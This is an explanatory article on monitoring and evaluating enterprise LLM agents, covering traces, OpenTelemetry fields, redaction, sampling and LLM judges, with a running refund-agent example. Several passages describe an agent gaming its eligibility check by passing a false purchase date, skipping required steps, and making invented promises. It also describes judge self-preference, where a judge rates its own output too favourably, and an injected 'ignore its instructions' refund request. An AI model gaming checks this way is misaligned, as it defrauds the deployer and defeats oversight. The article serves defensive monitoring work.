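# LLM Observability and Online Evaluation in Enterprise Deployments

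## What LLM monitoring tools do and why ordinary monitoring is not enough

LLM observability means recording what an application built on a large language model (LLM) does while people use it, and checking the records for problems. It includes online evaluation, in which software scores the application's live output for correctness, safety, or other qualities the business cares about. Businesses that already monitor their servers need these tools too, because a language model can give a wrong answer while every server is working normally.

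A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. To make it useful, a business adds other parts. It writes instructions describing the job and its rules. It connects a store of documents, such as returns policies, and software picks the passages relevant to each request and adds them to the model's input (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). It also gives the model tools, which are functions in ordinary software that the model can call. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* separates data tools, which look something up, from action tools, which take actions such as sending an email or updating a customer's record. When the model decides which steps to take, the application is an agent. An agent runs in a loop. The model requests a tool call, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the model produces a reply with no tool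 call.

The deployer is the business that runs the application. The model provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the model and serves it to the deployer. The observability vendor supplies the software the deployer uses to store and read the application's records, though some deployers write this software themselves.

Suppose a retailer runs a refund agent that handles 1,000,000 conversations a month and is instructed to check that a customer is eligible before it pays. Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk of this kind in *trajectory-judge*, with seven tools and a written procedure. The agent must identify the customer, find the order, consult the policy that covers the item and check eligibility before issuing a refund. It may pay only the authorised amount, must pass ineligible cases to a person, and may state only what the records support in its reply. The simulated refund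 tool pays even if the agent has skipped the eligibility check, as Mohammadi expects a real payments system would. The software does not enforce the procedure, so an agent can break it without causing an error.

### What server monitoring misses

Engineers traditionally monitor a system's response time (latency), availability, throughput, use of computing resources and error rate. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 sources, points out that a machine-learning system can stay available and return technically valid responses while the quality of those responses falls. Suppose a customer asks the refund agent whether opened headphones can be returned. The agent replies within two seconds that they can be returned for 60 days, when the policy allows only 30. The web server still returns HTTP 200, the code for success, and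 the operations team's charts show nothing unusual.

The usual conventions for recording what software does make the same assumption about success. OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for such records, and its *Traces* defines a status for each recorded step. The default status means the step finished without an error, and the error status is for events such as a server failure. A refund to the wrong person therefore gets the same status as a correct refund if the step finishes without an error.

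Failures can also start outside the model. In *Failure Atlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) describe stress-testing a gateway, software that routes requests to several model providers, and finding that parts of conversations disappeared. Two processes serving the same conversation had each read its history, added a turn, called the model and written the history back, and the second write erased the first. The model then answered from a conversation with a turn missing. Every request returned HTTP 200, and latency and error rate did not change. Pandey and Singh noticed the problem only because a separate measure of whether the model kept to its assigned persona dropped under heavy traffic. They conclude that silent failures are the most damaging in this layer because people notice and fix the loud ones. Two of the five failures they catalogue are silent, so the conclusion rests more on this reasoning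 than on a count.

Adding more automated tests, the ordinary remedy, only partly closes the gap, and *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) gives several reasons. The same prompt can produce slightly different outputs each time, even with the model's randomness setting at zero. A right answer can be worded in many ways, so a test that compares strings of text can reject correct answers. What counts as a good answer often depends on context that nobody has written down. Checking such output therefore requires something closer to reading it for meaning.

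### Traces, evaluations and error rates

LLM monitoring tools work from *traces*, the stored records of everything an application did to handle one request or conversation. For the refund agent, a trace might hold the customer's complaint, five tool calls with their results, and the reply. Each step in a trace is a *span*. The eligibility check, for example, is a span with a start time, an end time and details of the call. Each span includes the identifier of its trace and, except for the first, the identifier of the step above it, so software can put the spans back in order.

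A trace records only the application's side of an interaction. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment the agent acted on. For example, a trace may show that an agent told a customer "Your refund is on its way," but only the payments database can confirm that the money left the account.

*Offline evaluation* scores an application on a fixed test set before release, as when the retailer runs new instructions against 200 past requests with known correct decisions. *Online evaluation* scores real traffic after release, such as a sample of last night's refund conversations. Live traffic comes without reference answers, as LangChain's *Evaluation concepts* notes, so the scorer has to assess quality without knowing the right answer. Teams generally use both methods. Langfuse's *Core Concepts* gives the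 example of a support chatbot whose developers want a less formal tone. The offline test shows that the tone has improved but that some replies now miss important links, so the developers revise the instructions, test again and release. They then score live conversations and add any unforeseen cases to the test set.

An *LLM judge*, a language model prompted to score another model's output or trace, does much of the scoring. The retailer might give a judge the full trace and ask whether the agent confirmed eligibility before it paid. A *guardrail* is a check that runs earlier, during the request, and can block or change the input, the output or a tool call. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a message orders the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000, and a set of filters should stop it before the refund function runs. A *trigger* is a logged instance of a guardrail firing.

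Judges and guardrails both make mistakes, and three numbers describe them. Suppose that the refund agent skips the eligibility check in 10,000 of the month's 1,000,000 conversations, and that a detector flags 8,000 of these. Its *recall*, the share of real failures that it flags, is 80%. Suppose it also flags 19,800 of the 990,000 faultless conversations. Its *false-alarm rate*, the share of faultless cases that it flags, is 2%. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are real failures, here 8,000 out of 27,800, or about 29%. In general, if a share *p* of conversations contain the failure, a detector with recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f* has

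precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

So precision depends on how common the failure is, while recall and the false-alarm rate don't necessarily. If the agent improves and skips the check only 1,000 times a month, the same detector's precision falls to about 4%, even though the detector is no worse. This is why Mohammadi puts recall and false alarms first when comparing judges on a test set where three in four runs are faulty, a far higher share than any deployer would expect.

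### Six kinds of failure

The failures a deployer needs to detect differ in where the evidence for them lies, and on that basis they fall into six kinds.

*Technical faults* are failures of the underlying system, such as a provider outage, a tool timeout or a request that the provider rejects. Server monitoring catches many of them. In one case that Pandey and Singh describe, 100 test agents all retried at the same fixed interval after a momentary provider error. Their synchronised retries exceeded the provider's rate limit each time, and a quarter of the requests failed permanently. A failure like that is hard to overlook, but their catalogue also includes a gateway fault that raises no alarm. It mislabels parallel tool calls and merges their arguments into one garbled request.

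*Faults visible in one reply* include a misstated policy, an insult, and another customer's address. Some are detectable from the reply alone, while others require a reference to compare it with. For example, one of the faults Mohammadi planted is an invented promise at the end of an otherwise correct message, which looks like good service to anyone who does not know what the retailer offers.

A scorer that evaluates one reply at a time misses *faults visible only across turns*. For example, the refund agent might approve a return in its second message and deny having done so in its sixth, or keep asking for an order number that the customer has already given. Each message could pass on its own. LangChain's tools group the turns of a conversation into a thread so that an evaluator can score the whole conversation. The missing turns in Pandey and Singh's gateway would also fall into this category,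 because faults are grouped by where the evidence appears, which may not be where the cause lies.

*Faults in an agent's steps can leave its reply unchanged*, as the refund agent shows. Mohammadi copied correct runs of the simulated refund desk and introduced one fault into each copy. With four of the six types of fault, including the skipped eligibility check, the reply stayed identical to the last character. A judge that reads only the request and the reply cannot tell these faulty runs from the correct ones, however capable it is. The damage depends on the customer. Someone who was owed a full refund receives the right sum by luck, while someone who should have paid a restocking fee receives too much. Naveed and colleagues add other faults that a satisfactory final answer can conceal, including needless loops and tool calls with invalid arguments.

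*Gradual changes in quality* may not be visible in any single conversation. An agent might wrongly refuse 4% of eligible customers in March and 7% in June, yet each refusal in June would look much like those in March. Commey lists several possible causes. Providers update their models, sometimes without a new version label. Staff revise the instructions for one purpose and unintentionally change other behaviour. Customers begin to ask for different things. Revised instructions can also cause abrupt changes. When Commey appended a set of generic rules to the prompts of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, the number of document-based questions on which it met the test's citation and content requirements fell from 26 out of 30 to 9. Thirty questions and one small model are limited evidence, but the added rules were of a kind that people write to improve a model's answers. Detecting a change is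 also easier than interpreting one. Naveed and colleagues caution that a shift in a model's outputs does not by itself establish worse performance, and the retailer's total refusals might rise only because more customers are returning things late.

*Conduct that passes for good work* is the hardest to detect because the trace looks right. For example, the refund agent might handle an order outside the returns window by giving the eligibility tool a later purchase date. The trace would then show a check, a favourable result and a refund of the authorised amount, in the proper order. A reviewer would find the problem only by comparing the date in the tool call with the date on the order. The trace would look the same whether the agent had made a mistake or had learned that a later date gets refunds approved.

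*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents real cases in which errors turned into convincing text. Wu runs a personal assistant built on several language models, with about 40 scheduled jobs. A logging bug stored an error page where the assistant expected news, and the model wrote an industry analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face hosts AI models) and sent it out as a routine digest. Every automated test passed. Wu calls this behaviour "fail-plausible" and counts 4 such incidents among 22 silent failures, most of which came to light only when a person read the output. Wu studied a single system and classified the incidents without independent annotators, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. The mechanism seems likely to, since a model that receives an error message as part of its input will often write a fluent continuation, as it does with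 any other text.

### The main types of product

*Tracing platforms* store traces, let staff search and read them, and run evaluators over them. Anthropic describes one such platform, Langfuse, as an open-source option that deployers can host themselves, which suits businesses that must keep their data in a particular place. *General monitoring suites* have added LLM modules to products that engineers already use for servers. For example, the product list accompanying Honeycomb's *Observability vs. Monitoring for AI Systems* (2026) includes agent and LLM observability, log analytics and time-series metrics. *Cloud guardrail services* check text on request and return a verdict, as OpenAI's moderation service does for hate speech, harassment and violence. The boundaries between these categories are shifting. *The 10 Coolest AI Observability And Governance Tools Of 2026 (So Far)* (Whiting, 2026)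 reports that the database company ClickHouse bought Langfuse in January 2026, and that in April Cisco bought Galileo, whose platform combines evaluation with guardrails, and plans to pair it with Splunk, Cisco's general monitoring suite.

LLM monitoring tools take traces, spans and alerts on error rates from application monitoring. They also compare live data with an earlier reference period, a method from machine-learning monitoring, which was developed for models that classify or predict. The tools added ways to score free text and, with agents, the steps that produced it.

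There is little independent evidence that any of this works. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources, 39 of which are tool websites. Of the 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or product, 45 offer no formal evaluation of it, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and nine report an evaluation in live production. Independent evidence is especially scarce for generative AI, where most of the available material is vendors' own claims and other unreviewed sources.

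## Recording what the application did

Scorers and reviewers work from stored traces, so they cannot find a failure that does not appear in them. Whether a failure appears depends on the *instrumentation*, the code that writes spans while the application runs, and on how much the deployer configures that code to store.

### How spans join into a trace

A developer can instrument model calls by hand. Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, does this with a short function that the application uses to call Anthropic's models. The function opens a span, records the provider and the model requested, and sends the request. When the response arrives, it adds the name of the model that answered, the reason the model stopped writing, and the number of tokens (the fragments of text by which providers measure and charge for usage). If the request fails, it records the type of error.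 It then closes the span, which sets the duration. Automatic retries should happen inside the span. Otherwise, Holloran warns, a rejected request followed by a successful one looks like a single fast call.

Many agents run on a framework, ready-made software that supplies the loop of model calls and tool calls. An instrumentation library can attach to the framework and create the spans, so the deployer doesn't have to write them. The library's developers must find places in the framework where their code can attach, match the framework's operations to standard names, test the result and keep up with later changes. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reports that this takes substantial engineering time for each new framework, and OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of the work. A deployer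 on a new or fast-changing framework should therefore expect gaps in instrumentation.

Instrumentation can also sit outside the application, in a gateway that all model traffic passes through. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), written for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, lists what a gateway can record for every application at once: the model requested, the model that served the request, response times, token counts and errors. A gateway cannot record work that happens outside it. If the retailer's eligibility check is a function in its own software, the model's request for the check passes through the gateway, and the result passes through when the application sends it to the model in the next call. The gateway has no record of the check running, and if it stores no text, it has no record of the result either.

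Another method captures traces from the operating system. In October 2026 OpenTelemetry released version 1.0.0 of a tool that does this for running Linux programs without changes to their source code (OpenTelemetry, 2026). It starts with request rates, errors and response times, which stay normal when a refund agent misquotes the returns policy.

Spans from different systems join one trace only if the application passes the trace's identifier along. When the application calls a separate system, such as the payments service, it sends the identifiers of the trace and the current span with the request. If the payments service has its own instrumentation, it records its spans under those identifiers. OpenTelemetry has conventions for doing this over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, though Wang cautions that not every MCP implementation follows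 them. If the identifiers are lost, the payments spans form a separate trace, and a reviewer reading the agent's trace can see that the agent requested a refund but not what the payments service did with the request.

Each new customer message often starts a new trace, so a conversation needs its own identifier. The standard field is `gen_ai.conversation.id`. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* tells library developers to fill it in when they have the value readily available, for example because the framework manages the conversation history. A deployer whose application keeps its own history has to add the identifier. Without it, if the agent approves a request in its second message and denies it in its sixth, the two messages are in unrelated traces, and an evaluator that scores whole conversations cannot link them.

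### One refund, span by span

Suppose a customer asks on 20 November to return headphones bought on 3 November. The refund agent looks up the order, checks eligibility, issues the refund and replies. It calls the model four times because the model needs the result of each step to choose the next. The table shows the resulting trace, with OpenTelemetry field names, invented values and a placeholder model name. The agent span follows OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* and is the parent of the other seven spans.

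| | Span | Stored with content capture off | Added with content capture on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `invoke_agent refund-agent` | `gen_ai.agent.version`: 4.2; `gen_ai.conversation.id`: conv_831 | `gen_ai.system_instructions`: the agent's rules |
| 2 | `chat model-x` | `gen_ai.request.model`: model-x; `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`: 2,140 | `gen_ai.input.messages`: the customer's request; `gen_ai.output.messages`: a call to `lookup_order` |
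| 3 | `execute_tool lookup_order` | `gen_ai.tool.name`: lookup_order; `gen_ai.tool.call.id`: call_1 | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`: order 5512; `gen_ai.tool.call.result`: headphones, $80, bought 3 November |
| 4 | `chat model-x` | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`: 2,230 | `gen_ai.output.messages`: a call to `check_eligibility` |
| 5 | `execute_tool check_eligibility` | `gen_ai.tool.name`: check_eligibility | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`: order 5512, bought 3 November; `gen_ai.tool.call.result`: eligible, $80 |
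| 6 | `chat model-x` | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`: 2,310 | `gen_ai.output.messages`: a call to `issue_refund` |
| 7 | `execute_tool issue_refund` | `gen_ai.tool.name`: issue_refund | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`: order 5512, $80; `gen_ai.tool.call.result`: accepted |
| 8 | `chat model-x` | `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons`: stop | `gen_ai.output.messages`: "Your refund is on its way" |

The third column is enough to catch some faults in the agent's steps. If the agent skips the eligibility check, span 5 is missing. If it pays before checking, the start times show the order, and a needless loop appears as a repeated tool name.

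The third column doesn't show errors in what the agent wrote or passed to a tool. Suppose the customer had bought the headphones on 3 October, outside the 30-day window, but the agent had given the eligibility tool the date 3 November. The third column could still be identical to that of a correct refund, as it could if the agent had paid $800 or promised a free replacement in its reply. An LLM judge working from this trace would have only a list of tool names to read.

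Some of the default fields help explain a change in quality. The agent's version number separates conversations before and after a change to its instructions, but only if staff remember to raise the number. The version number is needed because the instructions themselves count as content. `gen_ai.response.model` holds the exact name of the model that answered, which can differ from the one requested. This field does not help when a provider updates a model and keeps the label, a case Commey raises. `gen_ai.provider.name` is less reliable. Many companies offer models through an interface compatible with OpenAI's, and OpenTelemetry acknowledges that the recorded provider may differ from the real one.

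### Conventions that are still changing

These names can still change, because the conventions all carried the label "Development" when Holloran described them on 4 December 2026, although some trade posts call them stable. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes to them in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41. In June 2026 OpenTelemetry moved them out of its main collection into their own repository, and its page *Moved* is now at the old address. According to Wang, the move was meant to let the conventions develop on their own schedule. The new repository had no official release as of 21 August. The table above uses names from shortly before the move.

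Renaming an attribute can break monitoring without causing an error. Version 1.37 of OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. After the upgrade, a chart or alert that still filters on the old name matches no spans, so a count of failures can drop to zero even if the application is still failing. Two libraries in one application can also use different names for the same attribute, because *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* tells developers of older libraries to keep emitting their existing names unless the deployer opts in to the newer ones.

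Even fields with the same name can mean different things. Providers can cache the repeated opening of a prompt and charge less for it. Holloran explains that OpenAI's count of input tokens includes the cached part, while Anthropic's leaves it out. For a request of 10,000 tokens with 9,000 in the cache, OpenAI reports 10,000 and Anthropic reports 1,000. If the retailer copied both figures into the same field, switching from OpenAI to Anthropic would make it look as if the agent had begun to lose most of its conversation history. Under the convention, instrumentation should add the cached tokens back in when a provider leaves them out.

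Holloran advises pinning the version of each instrumentation library and upgrading deliberately. Deployers can also correct the names afterwards in a collector, a program that receives spans from several applications, edits them and forwards them to the trace store. Honeycomb's *OpenTelemetry Collector Configuration for LLM Observability* (2026) covers this and how to remove sensitive text.

### Whether to store the text

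Content capture is off by default under OpenTelemetry's conventions. Holloran describes one setting with four values: store no content, store it on the spans, store it in separate event records, or store it in both. OpenTelemetry's stated reasons for the default are that prompts and replies take up a lot of storage, that regulations may restrict what a business can keep, and that engineers who need to know why a server is slow shouldn't automatically be able to read customers' messages.

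Wang describes an option in TrueFoundry's gateway, "Exclude Request Data", that strips inputs and outputs from exported spans but keeps token counts and timings. This implies that the gateway exports the text unless someone selects the option. The Langfuse traces in *Spring AI Observability with Langfuse, OpenTelemetry, and Arconia* (Vitale, 2026) show the prompt, the reply and the tool calls. A retailer can check what it is storing by looking for a customer's words in a recent trace.

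Firms have good reasons to leave the text out of traces. Customers type home addresses and card numbers into chat windows, tool results contain account details, and instructions and tool calls sometimes contain passwords or access keys. Anyone who breaks into the trace store gets all of this, and Holloran suspects that a deployer's tracing vendor has looser access controls than the deployer's main database. Privacy law also adds work. In Europe, for example, a customer can in many circumstances require a business to erase personal data, including copies in traces.

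Turning off content capture removes most of the detection that this kind of monitoring was meant to provide. OpenObserve, another vendor, notes that engineers can usually fix a slow database query without reading the data it returned, but to find out why a model gave a bad reply they usually have to read the prompt and the reply. Vendors have an interest in customers storing more, but the refund trace supports the point. Without the content, the retailer can count skipped checks but cannot tell whether any reply was true.

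For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends that the application send conversation text to separate storage with its own access rules and put only a reference on the span. Engineers can then study timings without access to conversations, while a judge or an authorised reviewer can follow the reference to the text. OpenTelemetry's documentation from before the move still listed a common format for these references as future work, so a deployer cannot assume that its trace viewer can follow them.

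Each model call's input contains the conversation so far, so the customer's first message appears in all four model calls in the refund trace. Long inputs can exceed a trace store's size limit for one field, and some instrumentation shortens messages to fit. A judge might then receive the end of a conversation without the order details at the start, and mark a correct refund as unsupported.

### Redaction

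*Redaction* removes or masks personal data and keeps the rest of the text. It can run inside the application, which keeps raw text out of the telemetry system, or in a collector on the way to the trace store, which lets one set of rules cover many applications.

How much reviewers can learn from redacted records depends on how the data is replaced. If every name, address and date becomes the same placeholder, a reviewer can still judge the agent's tone and its account of the policy, but can no longer tell that the agent read out another customer's address, or that the purchase date in the eligibility check differs from the date on the order. Replacing each value with a consistent code, so that order 5512 always becomes the same code, preserves some of this information. Software can then still confirm that the agent refunded the order it had looked up. It can also detect that two dates differ,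 but not which came first or whether the purchase fell within 30 days. A deployer can preserve that information by running such comparisons on the raw values before redaction and storing only the results.

Redaction software also makes mistakes. It can miss an address that a customer wrote in an unusual form, or remove a product name that looks like a surname.

### Which traces to keep, and for how long

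A busy deployer may keep only a sample of its traces. The simplest method decides whether to keep a trace when the trace begins. OpenTelemetry recommends setting fields such as the operation and the requested model when a span is created, so that the sampling software can use them in this decision. The model has not yet answered at that point, so the decision cannot depend on what it does. If the retailer keeps 5% of its 1,000,000 monthly conversations this way, it has 50,000 traces to study, but when a customer complains about a particular refund, there is a 95% chance that the trace was not kept.

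Other software waits until the trace is complete before deciding whether to keep it. A common rule keeps every trace that contains an error or a long delay and a small share of the rest. This works well for server faults, but a fluent reply that misstates the policy arrives on time and without an error, so the rule discards it at the same rate as a correct one. The retailer would do better to keep every trace in which the agent issued a refund, especially those without a prior eligibility check. Identifying these traces requires only the tool names, so it works with content capture off.

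Text stored separately from its trace can outlast the trace. OpenTelemetry recommends that instrumentation send the text to storage whether or not the sampler keeps the span. A retailer that does this and stores the text under the conversation's identifier could still read the conversation behind a complaint after losing the trace's timing data.

Beyond any legal minimum, the deployer has to decide how long to keep traces or accept its vendor's choice. OpenTelemetry sets no period, as Wang points out, and trace stores differ in how they retain data. Short retention causes the most trouble when a change is slow. The retailer's agent, for example, wrongly refused 4% of eligible customers in March and 7% in June. If the retailer deletes traces after 30 days and only notices the increase in June, it may still have its monthly totals, but it can't reread the March refusals to find out whether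 the agent got worse or the customers' requests changed. It also can't apply a new scorer to the deleted conversations. One solution is to keep a small random sample for a year and delete the rest early, which limits the personal data in storage.

### Steps and outcomes that never reach the trace

A trace omits any step that isn't instrumented. Tools often run in the deployer's own code, and OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add spans by hand for any tools that a library misses. If the refund trace has no `check_eligibility` span, either the agent skipped the check or the tool isn't instrumented. A reviewer can tell which happened if content capture is on, because the model's request for the check would appear in the output of span 4. Otherwise, the retailer might report checks as skipped when they took place.

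A person can also work outside the instrumented system. When the refund agent passes an ineligible case to a staff member who finishes it by phone, the trace ends at the handover, so it does not include a wrong decision made on the call.

Other evidence arrives after the trace ends. The trace in the table stops when the agent says that the refund is on its way. The bank may reject the payment the next day, the returned box may turn out to be empty, or the customer may dispute the amount six weeks later. These outcomes are often better evidence of a wrong decision than anything in the conversation, but they are recorded in the payments, warehouse and complaints systems. To use them, the retailer has to store a shared key, such as the order number, in both the trace and those systems, and keep the trace until the outcome is known. OpenTelemetry has a standard record for attaching a later verdict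 to a response, `gen_ai.evaluation.result`, with fields for a score, a label and an explanation. Wang stresses that this record only stores the verdict, which something else has to produce.

### The model's own reasoning

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer or call a tool. The agent that gave the eligibility tool a false purchase date may have misread the order or picked a date that would pass, and its reasoning might show which. A deployer that rents its model from one of the main providers cannot store the full reasoning, because the provider does not return it in readable form.

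Anthropic's *Thinking* states that no setting returns the raw reasoning of Claude models. On recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2, the reasoning field is empty unless the deployer requests a summary, which a different model writes. The response also includes the full reasoning in encrypted form for the application to send back on the next turn, so a trace may contain all of the reasoning but in a form reviewers can't read. Asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the reply is not a reliable workaround, because several of the newest models may refuse.

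OpenAI likewise withholds the raw text and returns a summary only on request, including for GPT-6.2 Astra. It also reports how many tokens the model used for reasoning. The retailer could use a sudden rise in that number to detect that its agent has begun to struggle with some kind of request, but not to find out why. Even a requested summary may be missing. One reply in *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum about the older o3 models, describes this as known behaviour, particularly when the request includes tools, as an agent's requests do. The same reply mentions an improved system for GPT-5. Google also offers optional summaries, which it describes as synthesised from the model's raw thoughts.

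A summary is weaker evidence than the original. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but they may omit a detail a reviewer needs, such as a clause about a date, and a deployer has no original to check them against. Open-weight models, which their developers publish for others to run, are the exception. A deployer that runs one on its own machines can record all the text the model generates. A user in the forum thread *Purpose of response.reasoning_text* reports full access to the reasoning of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model.

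Even full access to the written reasoning would leave a gap, because a model can work out a step without writing it down. Anthropic notes that a Claude model may skip written reasoning altogether on a simple request. The provider then has no text to return, and the deployer has to judge the step from the tool the model called next, the arguments it passed and the reply it wrote. If content capture is off, only the tool's name is recorded of these.

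## Scoring live conversations automatically

Nobody will read most of the traces that a busy deployment stores, so deployers rely on automatic scores to find the bad ones. The scores come from code that checks fixed rules, LLM judges that assess meaning, and user behaviour. Commey suggests first breaking a vague requirement into testable properties. For a chatbot that answers from documents, "accurate" might mean that the documents support every claim, dates and numbers match the source, and the bot declines to answer when the documents are insufficient. Code can compare the numbers, but deciding whether a passage supports a claim usually requires an LLM judge.

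### Checks written in code

A code check is an ordinary function that receives part of a trace and returns a score. Langfuse's *Evaluate Production Traffic* recommends code for questions with a definite answer, such as whether the output is valid JSON (a common data format) or contains the required fields. A code check costs almost nothing to run, so the retailer can apply it to all 1,000,000 monthly conversations.

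Code can check much of the refund agent's written procedure. Whenever a trace contains a call to `issue_refund`, a function looks for an earlier call to `check_eligibility` with the same order number and the result "eligible". It then compares the amount paid with the amount authorised, and the purchase date passed to `check_eligibility` with the date `lookup_order` returned. The date comparison catches an agent that supplies a later date to get a refund approved. Without content capture, the function can only confirm that some eligibility check came before the refund.

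AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations is now generally available* (2026) describes a service that can compare an agent's run with an expected sequence of tool calls. Classmethod's *I tried the batch evaluation (Preview) of AgentCore Evaluations* explains two of the settings. One requires the expected tools in order but allows other calls in between. The other only requires every expected tool to appear, so an agent that pays first and checks eligibility afterwards would pass. According to Classmethod, these comparisons don't run on live traffic. A deployer using the service would have to write its own function to check tool calls in live conversations.

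The retailer can confirm that the money moved by comparing the trace with the payments database inside its own systems. It can then send the resulting score to the trace store, which Langfuse allows through its API.

Code-based checks find only the faults that someone thought to define, and changes in the data can break them. If the payments tool starts reporting amounts in cents, an $80 refund looks like $8,000 and every refund immediately starts failing the check.

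### One judge, from trigger to stored score

The retailer might want to know how often the agent tells customers something the retailer's records don't support, such as a 60-day return window or an invented free replacement. The agent can word these claims in many ways, so an LLM judge is suited to detecting them. Langfuse's *LLM-as-a-Judge* divides the set-up into an *evaluator*, which holds the judge's prompt, model and possible scores, and a *rule*, which selects the traffic to score.

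The rule here matches the span `invoke_agent refund-agent`, the top span of each trace, and samples 5% of the matches. Langfuse says one assessment typically costs $0.01 to $0.10. If each conversation produces one trace, judging all of them would cost $10,000 to $100,000 a month, and judging 5% would cost $500 to $5,000. LangChain's rules can also select runs that called a particular tool, that a user rated badly, or that another evaluator scored low. The retailer might add a second rule to judge every refund above $200.

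A Langfuse evaluator gives the judge only the span that matched the rule, without the spans above, below or beside it. The tool results in the refund trace sit on separate spans, so by default the judge would receive none of them. The retailer's developers therefore have to copy the customer's messages, the reply, the relevant policy text and the list of tool calls with their results onto the top span. The evaluator's prompt has a variable for each of these.

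A short rubric for this judge could read:

> Decide whether the agent's reply tells the customer anything that the records do not support. The records are the policy text and the tool results. What the customer says is a claim, not a record.
>
> **unsupported**: The reply states a rule, deadline, fee or amount that differs from the records, promises something the records do not provide for, or says an action has happened when its tool call is missing or failed.
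>
> **supported**: Every such statement matches the records. A reply can be curt, long or unwelcome to the customer and still be supported.
>
> **cannot_tell**: Use this only if the policy text or a tool result is missing or cut off. Name the missing item.
>
> **other_problem**: Add this label if the agent handled the request badly in some other way. Describe the problem.
>
> In your reasoning, quote the statement that decided the verdict and the record you compared it with.

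The judge returns one or more of the four labels and a written reason. Langfuse calls this a categorical score and can allow several labels at once. If a reply invents an offer of a free replacement, the judge should return `unsupported`, quote the promise and note that no policy line or tool result mentions a replacement.

Langfuse attaches the score to the span that the judge assessed, so a reviewer can filter for `unsupported` to find the request and the judge's reason. OpenTelemetry's standard record for verdicts would store the label in `gen_ai.evaluation.score.label`. The judge's own model call gets a separate trace, which shows the exact prompt it received. Scoring happens after the customer has the reply, so it can't stop a false promise from reaching them.

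### How much to judge at once

Judging only the final reply costs little and is enough to catch insults or a careless tone, but it can't detect a skipped eligibility check that leaves the reply unchanged. Judging each step shows where a fault occurred. Langfuse can run different evaluators on different spans, for example one for the relevance of retrieved documents and another for the reply. But a step can look reasonable alone and be wrong in context. A judge that reads the whole conversation can detect when one message contradicts another, though it needs a longer input and its score arrives later. LangChain, for example, waits until a conversation has gone idle before scoring it. Scores for whole sessions and single traces also need separate counts, and AWS's dashboard lists them separately. For the refund agent, a sensible division is to check the steps with code, judge each sampled request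 together with its tool results, and judge a smaller sample of whole conversations.

There is some evidence that pass/fail verdicts work better than graded scales. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) took 1,000 replies that users of a Chinese AI assistant had received well and 1,000 they had received badly, and asked language models to predict which were which. With a simple good-or-bad verdict, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 recognised between 56% and 65% of the bad replies. The same models recognised 43% to 59% on rating scales, and only 20% to 42% with rubrics that scored several dimensions. A neutral option made the results worse because models put many of the bad replies there, which is why the rubric above restricts `cannot_tell` to missing evidence. The comparison somewhat favours binary verdicts, since the users' feedback was also binary. A scale still makes sense for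 qualities such as tone, where the retailer wants to track gradual change and no single reply is clearly a failure.

Teams face a similar choice between one judge with a general rubric and a separate judge for each failure. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai et al., 2026) reports that judges given many criteria at once tend to return coarse scores that miss specific flaws. Separate judges also produce separate counts, so good scores for politeness don't hide a rise in false promises. But using several judges multiplies the cost, and they can still miss a failure that nobody named. Adding an `other_problem` label partly addresses this gap at little extra cost.

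Some judges, called agent judges, can look things up. You et al. point out in their survey that a judge confined to the text it receives cannot verify the state of a database, however well it reasons. An agent judge could query the payments system and find that a refund the trace records as accepted never arrived. Agent judges cost more, and their advantage on benchmarks of human preference was uneven in the survey's comparison. For the refund agent, the useful lookups are known in advance, so ordinary code can fetch the payment record and add it to the judge's input. A judge that chooses its own lookups is more useful for open-ended work, where nobody can predict which record will matter. Any such judge should have read-only access so that it cannot issue refunds itself.

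### Which model should do the judging

Using the application's own model as the judge is convenient because the retailer already has a contract with the provider and doesn't have to send customers' messages to another company. The main argument against it is *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to score its own output too favourably.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether strict pass/fail criteria remove this tendency. They used criteria that software can verify, such as whether a text avoids commas or a program passes a test, and counted how often each of 12 judges wrongly marked a failed criterion as passed. On the programming tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made this mistake 1.8 times as often on its own output as on unrelated models' output, and GPT-5 made it 20 times as often. GPT-5's ratio compares small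 error rates, since 97% of its verdicts were right. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. But Llama 4 Maverick was stricter with its own output on that benchmark, and Hong and colleagues likewise found that Claude Opus 4.7 underrated its own family in head-to-head comparisons, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured theirs.

Another reason to choose a different model is that the same model may share the agent's blind spots. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash pairs of replies in which only one had fixed a known error. The model picked the right one 88% of the time when it could fix that error on its own, and 72% when it could not. If the refund agent misreads a policy clause because its model can't reliably interpret it, the same model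 is a poor choice to check the reading.

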